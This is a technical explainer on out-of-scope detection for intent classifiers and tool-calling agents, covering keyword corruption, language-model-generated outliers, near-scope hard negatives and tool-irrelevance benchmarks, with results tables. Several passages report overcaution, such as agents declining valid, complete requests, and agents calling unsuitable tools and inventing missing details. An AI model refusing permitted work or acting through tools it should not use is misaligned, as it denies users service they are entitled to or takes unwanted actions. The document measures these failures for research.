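### Corrupting the keywords

Another way to make outliers is to damage the words that carry an in-scope request's meaning. In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) of Amazon used a program to find the keywords in each training request. The program either deleted each keyword or replaced it with five random letters, with equal probability. "Looking for a gaming laptop" could become "looking for a" or "looking for a XYCVD QSDER". They made one outlier for every five training requests.

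The corrupted text keeps the frame of an ordinary request, so the detector can't accept it just because it starts with "looking for a". RoBERTa made this kind of mistake when Zhang and colleagues masked the words that a banking intent shared with a similar, unsupported one. One masked request kept "what day" and "my water" but lost the words for paying and the bill. RoBERTa still classified it as a request for a bill's balance, with 84% confidence.

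Arora, Jain and Merugu tested the method on six datasets of real customer requests, using a small sentence encoder as the classifier:

| Dataset | Out-of-scope recall | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress (mattresses) | 56.3% → 68.1% | 63.2% → 67.2% |
| Curekart (fitness supplements) | 29.3% → 59.2% | 51.1% → 70.9% |
| PowerPlay11 (online gaming) | 79.8% → 66.5% | 61.2% → 63.9% |
| ALC (shopping) | 59.4% → 84.4% | 76.9% → 84.8% |
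| ADP (shopping) | 2.2% → 15.4% | 61.7% → 62.5% |
| OADP (shopping forum) | 0% → 0% | 46.2% → 45.9% |
| Average | 37.8% → 48.9% | 60.0% → 65.8% |

The results behind the averages vary widely. On PowerPlay11, recall fell by 13 points while F1 rose. The paper reports each detector's recall at the settings that maximized its F1, so the second detector may simply have missed more novelties in exchange for fewer false alarms. AUROC would help distinguish this trade-off from a real loss of detection ability, but the paper does not report it for these tests.

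On OADP, both versions missed all 56 novelties. The detectors had trained on ADP, whose requests come from a shopping assistant. OADP's requests come from a question-and-answer forum. Corrupted assistant requests still have the style of assistant requests, so they don't give the detectors examples of text from another source.

Corrupting keywords produces requests with a familiar frame and missing or meaningless content, which don't directly represent requests where another real word replaces the keyword. "What's my XYCVD?" is easy to reject because of the random letters, but "What's my horoscope?" contains only ordinary words. Deleting keywords helps train the detector to require evidence of a known intent, but it provides no examples of requests about other subjects.

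Corruption can also create mislabeled outliers. If the program deletes only "card" from "I lost my card and need a new one", the result still sounds like a lost-card request. If many outliers contain random letters, the detector might also start rejecting customers' spelling mistakes. Arora, Jain and Merugu do not test either risk separately.

### Removing the correct answer from the options

When the classifier is a language model, developers can create a negative example without changing the request. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) do this in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* by changing the list of intents the model can choose from.

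In their system, a small classifier handles each request first. If its features suggest that the prediction is unreliable, the system passes the request to the language model Llama 3.1-8B. The prompt describes the classifier's three most probable intents, and the model chooses one of them or answers that the request is out of scope.

To train the model for this task, the program makes two examples from each labeled request. The first shows the classifier's three best guesses, and the right answer is the correct intent. The second shows three random incorrect intents, and the right answer is "out of scope". At the bank, "What's my balance?" would appear with the options transfer, lost card and PIN change. The request is in scope for the bank, but none of the options fits it. Five requests per intent were enough for training.

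Zaera and colleagues tested the model on 6,492 real requests from their company's own system, which has 42 intents. When the language model handled every request, training had these effects:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope recall | 40.3% | 69.8% |
| Out-of-scope precision | 51.4% | 50.8% |
| In-scope accuracy | 76.8% | 85.6% |

The model caught many more novelties, but about half of the requests it flagged were still in scope. In-scope accuracy fell by 0.2 to 6.3 points on the three public datasets tested, SOFMattress, Curekart and PowerPlay11. Zaera and colleagues did not train a version without the negative examples, so some of the improvement may come from learning the intents and the format of the task.

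These negatives represent requests in the system's usual style that fit none of the available options. Unlike negatives made from mixed features or random letters, they use customers' real wording. But every request concerns something the system supports. None are about the weather or mortgages, so the model has to handle such questions by applying the same rule to new subjects.

The random options may also make the training examples too easy. With 42 intents, three random ones will often have nothing to do with the request. In use, the options are always the classifier's best guesses, so even an out-of-scope request has options that look relevant. The model could learn to answer "out of scope" only when the options seem unrelated, and then accept "How do I balance on the river bank?" because "balance" is on the list. Developers could make the negatives harder by removing the correct intent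 and showing the classifier's next three guesses, but they would need to check for overlapping intents. If the bank had separate intents for lost and stolen cards, removing one could leave the other as a reasonable answer.

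## How is a language model prompted to write examples of unseen classes?

Developers can give a language model the list of known classes and ask it first to name others that might plausibly occur alongside them, then to write texts for each new class in the style of the system's own data. This produces ordinary text about other subjects, which altering in-scope requests does not. In the main experiment, these outliers worked better than Wikipedia text, even though about half of a hand-checked sample belonged to known classes.

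That experiment tested Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning (CoNAL), the method for which Xu and colleagues designed the contrastive loss. They wanted outliers that look like the training data but belong to a new class. Wikipedia text lacks the first property, and mixtures of in-scope texts lack the second.

### From an emotion to an outlier

One of their datasets, Emotion, contains tweets labeled by feeling. Suppose a classifier knows joy, anger and fear, and its developers have not thought of sadness. The method then works as follows:

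1. The program gives GPT-3 the instruction "Generate a diverse list of emotions" and the start of a list containing the three known labels. GPT-3 continues the list with labels such as curiosity, despair and disappointment.
2. The program repeats this five times and pools the labels, because a single list tends to stay within one narrow group.
3. It uses a thesaurus to remove synonyms of known labels. "Happiness" goes, for example, because joy is a known class.
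4. It picks one of the remaining labels at random, say despair. GPT-J, a smaller open model with 6 billion parameters, receives one labeled tweet from each known class, followed by the label "despair", and writes a tweet to match.
5. The program repeats step 4 until it has 100,000 outliers.

One tweet that GPT-J wrote for despair was "i love my friends but sometimes i feel like im not good enough". The example tweets in the prompt lead GPT-J to write in this informal style, which makes it harder for a detector to recognize outliers by their form alone.

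A person only has to write one instruction per dataset and spell out abbreviated labels, such as changing "LOC" to "Location". The thesaurus helps only when the labels are everyday words. It removed about 20% of the new labels for Emotion and for a dataset of questions, but only 2% for news genres and for relations between people or organizations.

For the bank, the program would prompt the model for a diverse list of banking requests, starting with balance, transfer, lost card and PIN change. The model might add mortgage, overdraft and card theft. Filtering with a thesaurus probably wouldn't remove card theft, although many customers would send the same message whether their card was lost or stolen.

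### Testing with held-out classes

Xu and colleagues removed classes from the training data of four datasets and used the removed classes as novelties. This gave 14 splits:

- **TREC-10** contains the TREC questions from the 2018 experiments, grouped into broad classes such as "human" and "location". Each of five splits leaves out one class.
- **AGNews** contains news items about the world, sports, business, and science and technology. Each of four splits leaves out one class.
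- **Emotion** also has four splits, one for each of its four largest classes.
- **TACRED** contains sentences that mention two entities, labeled by the relation between them, such as "employee of". Its single split keeps the six largest of 41 relations and leaves out the other 35.

The detector used the confidence of a BERT classifier. Because GPT-3 might have been trained on these public datasets, Xu and colleagues deleted the name of the held-out class whenever it appeared in the generated list. Developers would have no reason to do this in practice, so the researchers think the test probably underestimates the method.

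However, they left closely related labels in the list. The outliers still included despair and disappointment when sadness was held out, and one of the generated labels was "technology" when science and technology was held out. The test therefore shows that a language model can come close to a missing class of the same general kind, but it is weaker evidence about novelties that resemble nothing on the list.

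GPT-J might also have memorized texts from the test sets. To check, Xu and colleagues counted how many short word sequences in the generated texts also appeared in the test sets. For AGNews, the overlap was 4.1% for five-word sequences, compared with 13.1% for real examples of the held-out classes. Generated texts overlapped less than real ones on all four datasets, so copying is unlikely to explain the results.

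### Comparing sources of outliers

The table gives the AUROC for each source of outliers. Every row except the first uses the contrastive loss.

| Outliers | TREC-10 | AGNews | Emotion | TACRED | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 76.4% | 85.0% | 46.3% | 71.1% |
| Wikipedia text | 81.0% | 78.1% | 90.3% | 45.2% | 74.1% |
| Generated from an instruction only | 84.8% | 78.8% | 90.7% | 44.2% | 74.6% |
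| Generated from in-scope examples, without new labels | 88.4% | 80.5% | 92.8% | 49.7% | 77.9% |
| Full method | 90.8% | 82.6% | 93.4% | 50.9% | 79.4% |
| Generated from the held-out class's name | 92.0% | 84.9% | 94.2% | 51.2% | 80.6% |
| Real examples of the held-out classes | 98.3% | 91.7% | 98.8% | 63.1% | 88.0% |

(The four Wikipedia figures actually average 73.7%, but the printed average of 74.1% leads to the same conclusions.)

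Showing the model in-scope examples helped more than naming new classes. When GPT-J received only an instruction such as "Generate a news headline", its outliers were about as useful as Wikipedia text. Adding one in-scope example per class raised the average by 3.3 points, and adding new labels raised it by another 1.5 points. Outliers can help even without new labels because some of GPT-J's headlines happen to fall outside the known classes.

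The last rows suggest that the generated texts limit the method more than the generated names do. Giving GPT-J the exact name of the held-out class improved the average by only 1.2 points, while real examples of that class added another 7.4. So if the bank's developers already suspect that customers will ask about mortgages, a few real mortgage questions may help more than a longer list of invented classes.

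Detection on TACRED stayed close to chance with every kind of generated outlier. Xu and colleagues suggest that the classifier relies on the types of the two entities. If only one known relation links a person to a company, the classifier may predict that relation for any sentence about a person and a company. Outliers are also hard to write for this task, because each sentence must mark exactly one subject and one object. The program discarded about 90% of GPT-J's attempts for breaking this rule. With real examples and the uniform loss, the AUROC reached 89.0%, so BERT can learn to detect these novelties from suitable outliers.

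### How many generated outliers are really novel?

Mistakes can enter when the model names a class and again when it writes an example. Xu and colleagues checked both steps by hand. These are the labels that remained after the thesaurus filter:

| Dataset | New class | Known class | Not a plausible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-10 | 40.0% | 52.2% | 7.8% |
| AGNews | 81.7% | 3.3% | 14.9% |
| Emotion | 83.9% | 11.1% | 5.1% |
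| TACRED | 73.6% | 12.1% | 14.3% |

Results were worst on TREC-10 because its classes are broad. One of them, "entity", covers questions about all kinds of objects and events, so a generated label can have new wording and still fall within it. Similarly, the generated label "person" overlaps with the dataset's "human" class.

In a check of 100 generated texts from each of the four AGNews splits, 41% belonged to a new class, 50.5% belonged to a known one, and the rest were not plausible news. When the prompt included no new labels, 26% belonged to a new class. By comparison, about 69% of the requests that crowd workers wrote to be out of scope for CLINC150 were actually out of scope.

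Since 82% of the AGNews labels were new but only 41% of the texts were, most of the mistakes must have come from GPT-J. Its texts matched the style of the examples well but often didn't fit the label. For "relationships", it wrote about the swimmer Michael Phelps moving house while finishing his Olympic career, which a classifier could reasonably label as sports. For "technology", it wrote that Yahoo Japan was buying a majority stake in another company, which is business news.

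The bank could run into both problems. The label "card theft" itself overlaps with the existing class "lost card". "Mortgage" is a new class, but the model might write "Move 500 to my mortgage account", which the bank would handle as a transfer.

### What the noise does to a classifier

The uniform loss copes badly with these mistakes on a small dataset. The table gives in-scope accuracy followed by AUROC:

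| Outliers and loss | TREC-10 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 96.6% / 76.6% | 96.1% / 76.4% |
| Generated, uniform loss | 71.3% / 74.2% | 95.6% / 85.5% |
| Generated, contrastive loss | 96.4% / 90.8% | 96.2% / 82.6% |
| Real, uniform loss | 96.4% / 99.1% | 95.8% / 98.8% |
| Real, contrastive loss | 96.0% / 98.3% | 95.8% / 91.7% |

On TREC-10, training on generated outliers with the uniform loss lowered the classifier's accuracy by 25 points and made it slightly worse at detecting novelties. The less strict contrastive loss avoided this damage. But the uniform loss gave better detection when the outliers were real, and also on AGNews when they were generated. With real outliers, the average AUROC across the four datasets was 96.7% for the uniform loss and 88.0% for the contrastive loss.

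The damage on TREC-10 probably comes from the difference in size between the two training sets. Each split has about 2,800 labeled questions, compared with 100,000 generated ones. If half of the generated questions belonged to known classes, there would be about 18 mislabeled questions for every question in the labeled set.

A perfectly trained network would still give each in-scope question the right label, but a real one has to generalize from the examples it gets. In 5,000 training steps, it sees each labeled question about 70 times and each generated outlier about twice. It can memorize the labeled questions and learn from the outliers, which are much more varied, to give every class equal probability on questions of this kind.

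Xu and colleagues varied both sizes separately. On TREC-10, accuracy under the uniform loss began to fall with as few as 100 generated questions and fell sharply once the outliers outnumbered the labeled questions. With the contrastive loss, accuracy held steady and detection kept improving as they added outliers.

The AGNews experiments kept the 100,000 outliers and reduced the labeled data instead. With 30 labeled items, the uniform loss lowered accuracy by as much as 35 points compared with training without outliers. With 300, the drop was still more than 25 points. The contrastive loss lowered accuracy by less than 10 points with the smallest labeled sets and by almost nothing with 1,000 or more items.

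With fewer than about 3,000 labeled items, the uniform loss gave a worse detector than training without outliers, but from about 10,000 it gave a better one than the contrastive loss. A bank with a few hundred labeled requests should therefore use the contrastive loss for unchecked generated outliers. If it has tens of thousands, it could try the uniform loss and accept a small drop in accuracy.

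### Smaller models and fewer examples

The method does not need a very large language model. Xu and colleagues replaced GPT-J with generators as small as 125 million parameters, and all gave better results than training without outliers. Larger generators generally did better, but size made little difference on the Emotion dataset, where a tweet can name the feeling. Xu and colleagues expected models larger than GPT-J to help most with more abstract classes.

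GPT-J could also replace GPT-3 for naming classes. The average AUROC fell only from 79.4% to 78.7%. But GPT-J's lists were shorter and contained more errors, so the program had to request 100 lists instead of five and discard every label that contained punctuation.

Most of the 100,000 outliers were unnecessary, since a thousand were enough to improve results on all four datasets and most datasets needed far fewer. For all 100,000, naming the classes cost a few cents and writing the examples took several hours on one graphics card, so writing a thousand would take minutes.

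For these comparisons, Xu and colleagues measured classification and detection together by averaging the classifier's accuracy on the texts it answers over all thresholds, counting any answer to a novel text as an error. The full method raised BERT's average from 89.3% to 92.3%. Switching from BERT to the large version of RoBERTa, without any outliers, raised it by almost as much, 2.8 points. Generated outliers also improved the larger classifiers, but by less. If the bank can run a larger classifier, it should test one before building an outlier set.

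### Using the names without writing examples

Some later methods use a language model only to name new classes. *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) does this for photographs. It uses CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a piece of text, to compare each photograph with the names of known and invented classes. A photograph's score is the highest probability of any known class minus a quarter of the highest probability of any invented class.

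They wrote a different prompt for each kind of novelty:

- For far novelties, the language model first sorts the known classes into broad categories. It then names unrelated classes that look similar to those categories.
- For near novelties, it names lookalikes for each known class separately, such as other animals that resemble a horse.
- For fine-grained novelties, where everything belongs to one category such as birds, it lists species that are missing from the dataset.

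With the threshold set to keep 95% of in-scope images, this reduced the share of novelties accepted by about 2 to 4 percentage points in the three kinds of test. The bank could use the same distinction when prompting for text. A prompt for lookalikes of each known request would produce different outliers than a prompt for requests about other banking services.

This method involves no training, so a mislabeled example can't damage the classifier. But a name that overlaps with a known class still causes false alarms, and the program removes only exact matches. Names may also carry too little information. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), full captions worked better than words or descriptions in one comparison for images.

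### Have newer models reduced the noise?

Newer language models follow instructions better than GPT-J, so they probably ignore the requested label less often. But the main successors to CoNAL do not report a hand count of their generated texts, so there is no direct measurement of the improvement.

Most of these successors work on *text-attributed graphs*, collections of linked documents such as scientific papers that cite one another. The classifier uses both the text and the links, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of a classifier that uses only text.

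Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure with Large Language Models*, used GPT-4o-mini to write ten papers for each held-out class, with a title and an abstract. They gave the model the true names of these classes, so their test measures how well it writes examples but not whether it can anticipate what is missing. They also tried a second approach, in which GPT-4o-mini read 200 real papers without labels and marked those that fit no known class. The marked papers then served as outliers. The table compares the AUROC with that of the same kind of detector trained on real outliers:

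| Dataset | No outliers | Written by GPT-4o-mini | Marked by GPT-4o-mini | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.7% | 92.2% | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| Citeseer | 76.5% | 79.6% | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| Pubmed | 59.5% | 79.1% | 89.9% | 88.5% |
| Wiki-CS | 89.2% | 90.0% | 90.1% | 90.5% |

Generated papers came within two or three points of real ones on every dataset except Pubmed. On Pubmed, which had only one held-out class, two generated papers raised the AUROC from 59.5% to 66.9%, 10 raised it to 79.1%, and 20 raised it to 80.4%. A few examples can therefore be enough when developers know which class is missing.

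The marking approach gives an indirect idea of the remaining noise. On test sets with equal numbers of in-scope and novel papers, GPT-4o-mini judged 72% to 84% of them correctly, depending on the dataset. Xu, Yao and colleagues argue that its mistakes may help, because papers wrongly marked as novel often lie near the boundary between known and new classes. But they did not test this separately, and the TREC-10 results show how harmful such mistakes can be.

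Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Energy Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text-Attributed Graphs*, ask the model to anticipate the unseen classes. The prompt tells it to identify the main field of the known classes, choose a category outside them, consider the classes of the papers that the new paper will be linked to, and then write its text. They use separate prompts for near and far outliers.

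Unlike CoNAL's loss, their loss compares the energy of linked pairs and requires the outlier's energy to exceed the in-scope paper's by a fixed margin. The AUROC was 94.3% on Cora, 88.1% on Citeseer and 89.4% on Pubmed, compared with 93.0%, 84.5% and 84.6% for the best earlier methods. Replacing the generated text with random text from other datasets made detection worse.

The choice of generator mattered little when Ma and colleagues compared Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o-mini. The AUROC differed by about one point on Cora and Citeseer and two on Pubmed. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, did slightly better than GPT-4o-mini on all three datasets. These results suggest that a stronger model does not necessarily produce better outliers, but all four models are far behind the best ones of late 2026.

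### Finding new classes in unlabeled text

A language model can also take new classes from real texts instead of inventing them. *GLIP-OOD* (2025) samples unlabeled documents, asks a model which ones fit no known class, and has it name a category for each. *Both Topology and Text Matter* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off. Classes taken from unlabeled texts are realistic, but the model may mistake in-scope texts for new ones. Inventing classes from the known labels rarely produces such overlap, but the results may be unrealistic.

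The reported results do not clearly favor either approach. LLMGuard, which invents classes and writes examples, accepted fewer novelties than *GLIP-OOD* and the marking approach on all six datasets when each detector kept 95% of in-scope texts. On Cora, for instance, it accepted 42% of novelties, compared with 48% for *GLIP-OOD* and 47% for the marking approach. However, the AUROC results were mixed, and the three methods differ in other ways.

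Zhu, Wu and colleagues reduce the noise by judging groups of texts instead of single ones. Their program clusters unlabeled texts and keeps those nearest the center of each cluster. A language model assigns a few of these texts at a time to a known class or a new one. The program uses a cluster's central texts as outliers only if none of the cluster's most common categories is a known class. With these outliers, a standard detector accepted 23.6% of novelties on Cora as known, compared with 50.5% with no outliers. Skipping the selection of central texts raised the figure to 39.5%.

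This approach needs real texts that already include novelties. The bank could apply it to its conversation logs a few months after release, but until then it would have to rely on invented classes.

### Checking the generated texts

Developers can also have another model check each outlier. *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) applies a similar check to in-scope training data. One language model writes a conversation for a given intent, and a second model, which has a definition and an example of every intent, predicts the intent of each user message. The program discards any message whose predicted intent differs from the original. For outliers, the equivalent check would discard any text that the second model assigns to a known class.

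*How DDAIR you?* (2026) also checks in-scope data, but its method needs fewer resources. Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B write requests for each intent, and a sentence encoder identifies those closer to the examples of a different intent. The usefulness of this check suggests that small models newer than GPT-J still sometimes write requests for the wrong class.

Definitions would help the bank more than a thesaurus did in CoNAL. If the definition of "lost card" mentions stolen cards, the second model can discard requests about card theft. But a strict filter would also remove some of the most useful outliers. "Can I transfer my mortgage to another bank?" is out of scope, yet the word "transfer" might lead the second model to assign it to a known class. Someone at the bank should therefore check a sample of the discarded texts as well as those the filter keeps.

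## How are out-of-scope requests written that look like in-scope ones?

Developers can take parts of a supported request, such as its words or details, and have a language model use them in a new request that asks for something else. For the bank, one example is "Can I transfer my mortgage to another bank?" Training on such requests makes detectors much better at catching others of the same kind, and in several experiments it also helped with ordinary novelties. The main drawback is that an assistant trained this way can become too cautious with valid requests.

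### Reusing an intent's most common words

Li, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Generating Hard-Negative Out-of-Scope Data with ChatGPT for Intent Classification*, start from the vocabulary of each intent:

1. A program finds the five most frequent content words in the intent's requests. Content words carry meaning, so "balance" counts but "what" and "my" do not.
2. ChatGPT writes questions that contain two of these words but do not express the intent.
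3. ChatGPT checks each question, first against the intent that supplied the words and then against all the intents in the dataset.
4. People check the questions that remain.

CLINC150, for example, has an intent for translation. Suppose its frequent words include "say" and "Spanish". All of these questions contain both:

| Question | Outcome |
|---|---|
| "How do you say goodbye in Spanish?" | Rejected by the first check, because it asks for a translation |
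| "Can you say everything in Spanish from now on?" | Rejected by the second check, because CLINC150 has another intent for changing the assistant's language |
| "What do Spanish doctors say about afternoon naps?" | Accepted |

The second check matters because a model prompted to avoid one intent can easily write a request for another. CoNAL had no such check on its generated texts.

Using two words is a compromise. A question with only one, such as "What does the Spanish flag look like?", is unlikely to make a classifier predict translation. With three, such as "translate", "say" and "Spanish", it is hard to write a natural question that doesn't ask for a translation.

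For the bank's lost-card intent, the method might produce "Which team lost after a red card?" This question keeps the words that identify the intent, which keyword corruption would remove, but the user wants something different. The classifier then has to use the rest of the sentence, as with the balance-beam outlier.

The method produced 3,732 questions that share keywords with in-scope requests, covering five intent datasets. Li, Larson and Leach tested three classifiers and found these questions harder to detect than ordinary out-of-scope requests. Training on the generated questions improved detection of both kinds. After this training, BERT's AUROC on Banking77 was 99.6% for the generated questions and 98.9% for ordinary out-of-scope requests.

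It makes sense that the benefit carried over, because a detector that has learned to reject some requests containing familiar words should be even more likely to reject a request that contains none. Training on unrelated requests is less likely to help with similar-looking ones, because a classifier can separate weather questions from banking requests without learning that out-of-scope requests can also contain "lost" and "card".

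The 99.6% may be too optimistic, because ChatGPT wrote the training and test questions from the same kind of prompt. A detector could get some of them right by recognizing ChatGPT's phrasing. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) describes this problem in search systems. Training them on generated texts that looked relevant to a query but were not made the search results worse, partly because the systems learned shortcuts based on where a text came from. The 98.9% is better evidence of a general improvement, since the ordinary novelties did not come from the keyword prompts. (A later section covers controls for this problem.)

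A request can also resemble in-scope ones without sharing their words. "Undo yesterday's payment" is close to what the bank's assistant does, but it might contain none of the five most common words for transfers. And if the prompt supplies "transfer" and "account", a question about a footballer's transfer satisfies the prompt as well as one about a banking service that the assistant lacks.

### Reversing what the user wants

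Developers can instead keep most of a real request and reverse its meaning. In *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* (2024), researchers used GPT-4 to do this for Banking77, CLINC150 and a third intent dataset. They were testing the networks that represent requests as numbers.

Just telling GPT-4 to negate a request was unreliable. It turned "are there restrictions for carry-ons on Delta" into "are there no restrictions for carry-ons on delta", which is still a question about carry-on rules. The researchers therefore wrote a few negated intents by hand for each original intent, and GPT-4 rewrote each request to express one of them.

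For the lost card intent, the bank could write the negated intent "the customer has found the card". GPT-4 might then produce "I've found my card, so please don't block it", which shares most of its words with a real report of a lost card. But a negated request can belong to another supported intent. If the bank had an intent for unblocking cards, this request might be in scope, so it would need the same check against all intents.

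### Asking for something no tool can do

Most recent work on near-scope requests concerns *agents*, language models that carry out requests by calling tools. A tool is a program with a name, a description and a list of *parameters*, the details it needs. The bank's transfer tool, for example, might need an amount and a destination. For an agent, a novelty is a request that none of its tools can serve. Missing one can be more serious than giving a wrong answer, because the agent may call a tool anyway and move money.

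The simplest way to create an outlier is to keep the request unchanged and delete the right tool, much as Zaera and colleagues remove the correct intent. *Hammer* (2024) describes small models that became worse at noticing when no tool fitted as they became better at calling tools. To correct this, *Hammer* added 7,500 training examples in which the correct function was missing from the available functions and the right answer was an empty list.

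In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) gave the language model Mixtral 8x22B a tool's specification and asked it to write a related question that the tool could not answer. For a tool that looks up student records, the question might be about a student's grades. They also removed a required detail from other requests, so that the right response was to ask for it.

They then trained two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning showed each model only the correct response. Preference training showed it a correct and an incorrect response to the same request and taught it to prefer the correct one. The tests came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard benchmark for tool use:

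| Model and training | Declines when no tool fits | Correct calls when a tool fits |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, existing tool data | 41.1% | 57.9% |
| 4B, with generated questions | 67.5% | 51.7% |
| 4B, preference training | 77.4% | 54.0% |
| 8B, existing tool data | 36.3% | 62.2% |
| 8B, with generated questions | 61.0% | 57.5% |
| 8B, preference training | 78.1% | 62.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made both models decline requests more often, but it lowered their scores on valid requests by about 5 or 6 points. Preference training avoided this drop in the larger model. Half of the preference data contrasted correct tool calls with damaged or incorrect ones to preserve the ability to call tools, so the training method alone may not explain the difference.

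The unanswerable requests in BFCL often have little to do with the available tools. Near-scope training questions therefore seem to have helped with far novelties from another source, as they did for Li, Larson and Leach. But the existing training data contained few examples of declining, so adding examples of any kind of declining might have produced some of the gain. Ross and colleagues found that pairing tools with unrelated questions also improved the 4B model's results on their own harder test, though it made the model call tools too rarely.

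A model can do well on far novelties but poorly on near ones. xLAM, a 7-billion-parameter model, declined 79.8% of BFCL's unanswerable requests, the highest share among the open models tested. On *When2Call*, it chose the right kind of response only 42.7% of the time, the lowest share. *When2Call* is harder partly because a model that avoids a tool call must also choose correctly between asking for more information and saying that it can't help.

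By a manual estimate, 92% of the questions in *When2Call* were of good quality. That is a far better result than for the generated news items in the CoNAL experiment, but the tasks differed. Mixtral had to avoid one tool that was described to it, while GPT-J had to avoid several broad classes without seeing their definitions. The 92% estimate also covers questions that Mixtral was not asked to make unanswerable.

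### When the details fit the wrong tool

An out-of-scope request can resemble a supported one because it supplies the details a tool needs. "Invest 200 in government bonds" shares few words with a transfer request, but it gives an amount and a destination, so it would fit the parameters of the bank's transfer tool.

*Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces SABEval, a dataset built from groups of sibling tools that have identical parameters but different subjects. For example, one tool checks whether a Nintendo game is on sale and another does the same for PlayStation games. GPT-4o wrote requests for each tool, and the researchers paired each request with a sibling of the tool it was written for. A question about the price of a Spider-Man game in the Canadian PlayStation store would come with only the Nintendo tool available.

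They tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. When the request and tool were paired at random, no model called the tool more than 0.2% of the time. With sibling tools, the models made wrong calls for 10.5% to 41.9% of requests. Adding four more matching tool parameters raised the highest rate to 90.4%. A developer who tested only random pairs would conclude that wrong calls are rare.

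To check the cause, the researchers replaced one of the tool's parameters so that the details in the request no longer matched them all. For example, the Nintendo tool might have a parameter for whether to include downloadable extras instead of one for the region. For Qwen3-8B, one of the five models, this reduced wrong calls from 53.4% to 23.2%, although the tool was just as unsuitable before the change.

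Similar wording does not explain the result. In another experiment, the researchers moved details from the tool's parameters into its description. This made the tool and the request more similar by a standard measure of text similarity, but Qwen3-8B's rate of wrong calls fell from 83.1% to 57.1%. Outliers chosen only for shared words or high text similarity could therefore fail to expose this weakness.

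Several remedies had very different effects on Qwen3-8B. The table shows wrong calls for tools that played no part in training:

| Remedy | Original parameters | Four extra parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 82.4% |
| Telling the model to point out when no tool fits | 19.9% | 66.2% |
| One complete example of a correct refusal | 63.7% | 97.0% |
| A short description of such an example | 30.5% | 80.0% |
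| Changing the strength of selected internal connections | 4.3% | 11.1% |
| Fine-tuning on SABEval | 1.4% | 4.4% |

Putting one full near-scope example in the prompt made the model perform much worse, even though the example showed a refusal. Liu, Lin and colleagues suggest that the extra tool definition strengthened the model's tendency to match details to parameters. Training on many examples nearly eliminated the errors.

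The fine-tuning result has two weaknesses. The test used new tools, but the test requests came from the same GPT-4o procedure as the training requests. SABEval also contains no request that the offered tool can fulfill, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The published comparison gives no separate score for the fine-tuned model on valid requests.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) gives a clearer example of training on one kind of outlier failing to help with another. It trained a model on two kinds of request that needed no tool: general requests, and requests in the tools' subject area that asked for no action. The model declined every test request of the second kind. But when a request matched a tool's topic and asked for something the tool could not do, the model tended to call the tool anyway and invent any missing details.

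At first, a tool that looked relevant in the training data was always the right one to call. The researchers then added near misses, which are requests that match a tool's topic but not its function. The share of BFCL's unanswerable requests that the model handled correctly rose from 75.0% to 89.6%. This was about the same as before any of this training, so the near misses mostly repaired damage done by the other training data. They also made the model worse at confirmation with tools it had not seen before.

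Other fine-tuned models make the same kind of mistake. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) tested three models on 240 requests where the correct response was not to call a tool. The models made 17, 11 and 6 wrong calls, and in each case the tool's name or parameters overlapped with the request. Asked to "Find out about traffic laws in Texas", one model called a tool for searching lawsuits.

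### One step beyond a supported action

The hardest near-scope requests may be those that ask for a supported action under conditions that the system can't handle. Tzanis and Klontzas (2026), in *System 1 agents*, tested agents for biomedical research on 307 out-of-scope requests, which they divided into three groups:

- 92 far requests had nothing to do with the tools.
- 153 near requests asked for a related task that no tool performed.
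- 62 requests asked for a task that a tool did perform, but not on the given kind of input.

The last group was the hardest for every agent. One such request would be to outline the organs in an ultrasound image when the agent's tool for outlining organs accepts only CT scans. For the bank, an example might be "Transfer 200 to my account in Japan" if the assistant can transfer money only within one country. The verb, the amount and the mention of a destination account all fit the transfer tool, and only the word "Japan" puts the request out of scope.

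Declining more often is not enough, because an agent must also act on valid requests. The agents built on ordinary language models declined between 41.4% and 97.4% of all the out-of-scope requests. The two that declined most also made no tool call for 24.3% and 36.5% of valid, complete requests.

To write outliers of this kind, developers could adapt the remedy in *When Hard Negatives Hurt*. There, a language model breaks down what makes a document relevant to a query into separate requirements, then changes the text so that it violates one of them. The bank could list the conditions for a transfer, such as a domestic account, a single payment and an amount below the daily limit. A language model would then write requests that each break one condition:

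| Condition | Outlier |
|---|---|
| Domestic account | "Transfer 200 to my account in Japan" |
| Single payment | "Transfer 200 to savings every Friday" |
| Amount below the limit | "Transfer 200,000 to savings" |

The in-scope data needs valid counterparts to these requests, such as "Transfer 200 to savings". Otherwise, the classifier might learn to reject transfers in general. The method improved search systems, but the experiments did not test it on novelty detection. The bank would also have to decide whether a request over the limit is out of scope or whether the transfer service should respond with an explanation.

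Pairs of this kind also make good tests. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to generate 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version is possible and the other has a single change that should make the agent stop. An agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero.

Missing tools were the easiest of the eight kinds of change, with an average score of 67% across 17 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.7%, while GPT-4o, a much older model, scored 38.0%. Three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognized the missing tool in every pair where they had completed the possible version, so their remaining errors in this category came from failing at possible tasks.

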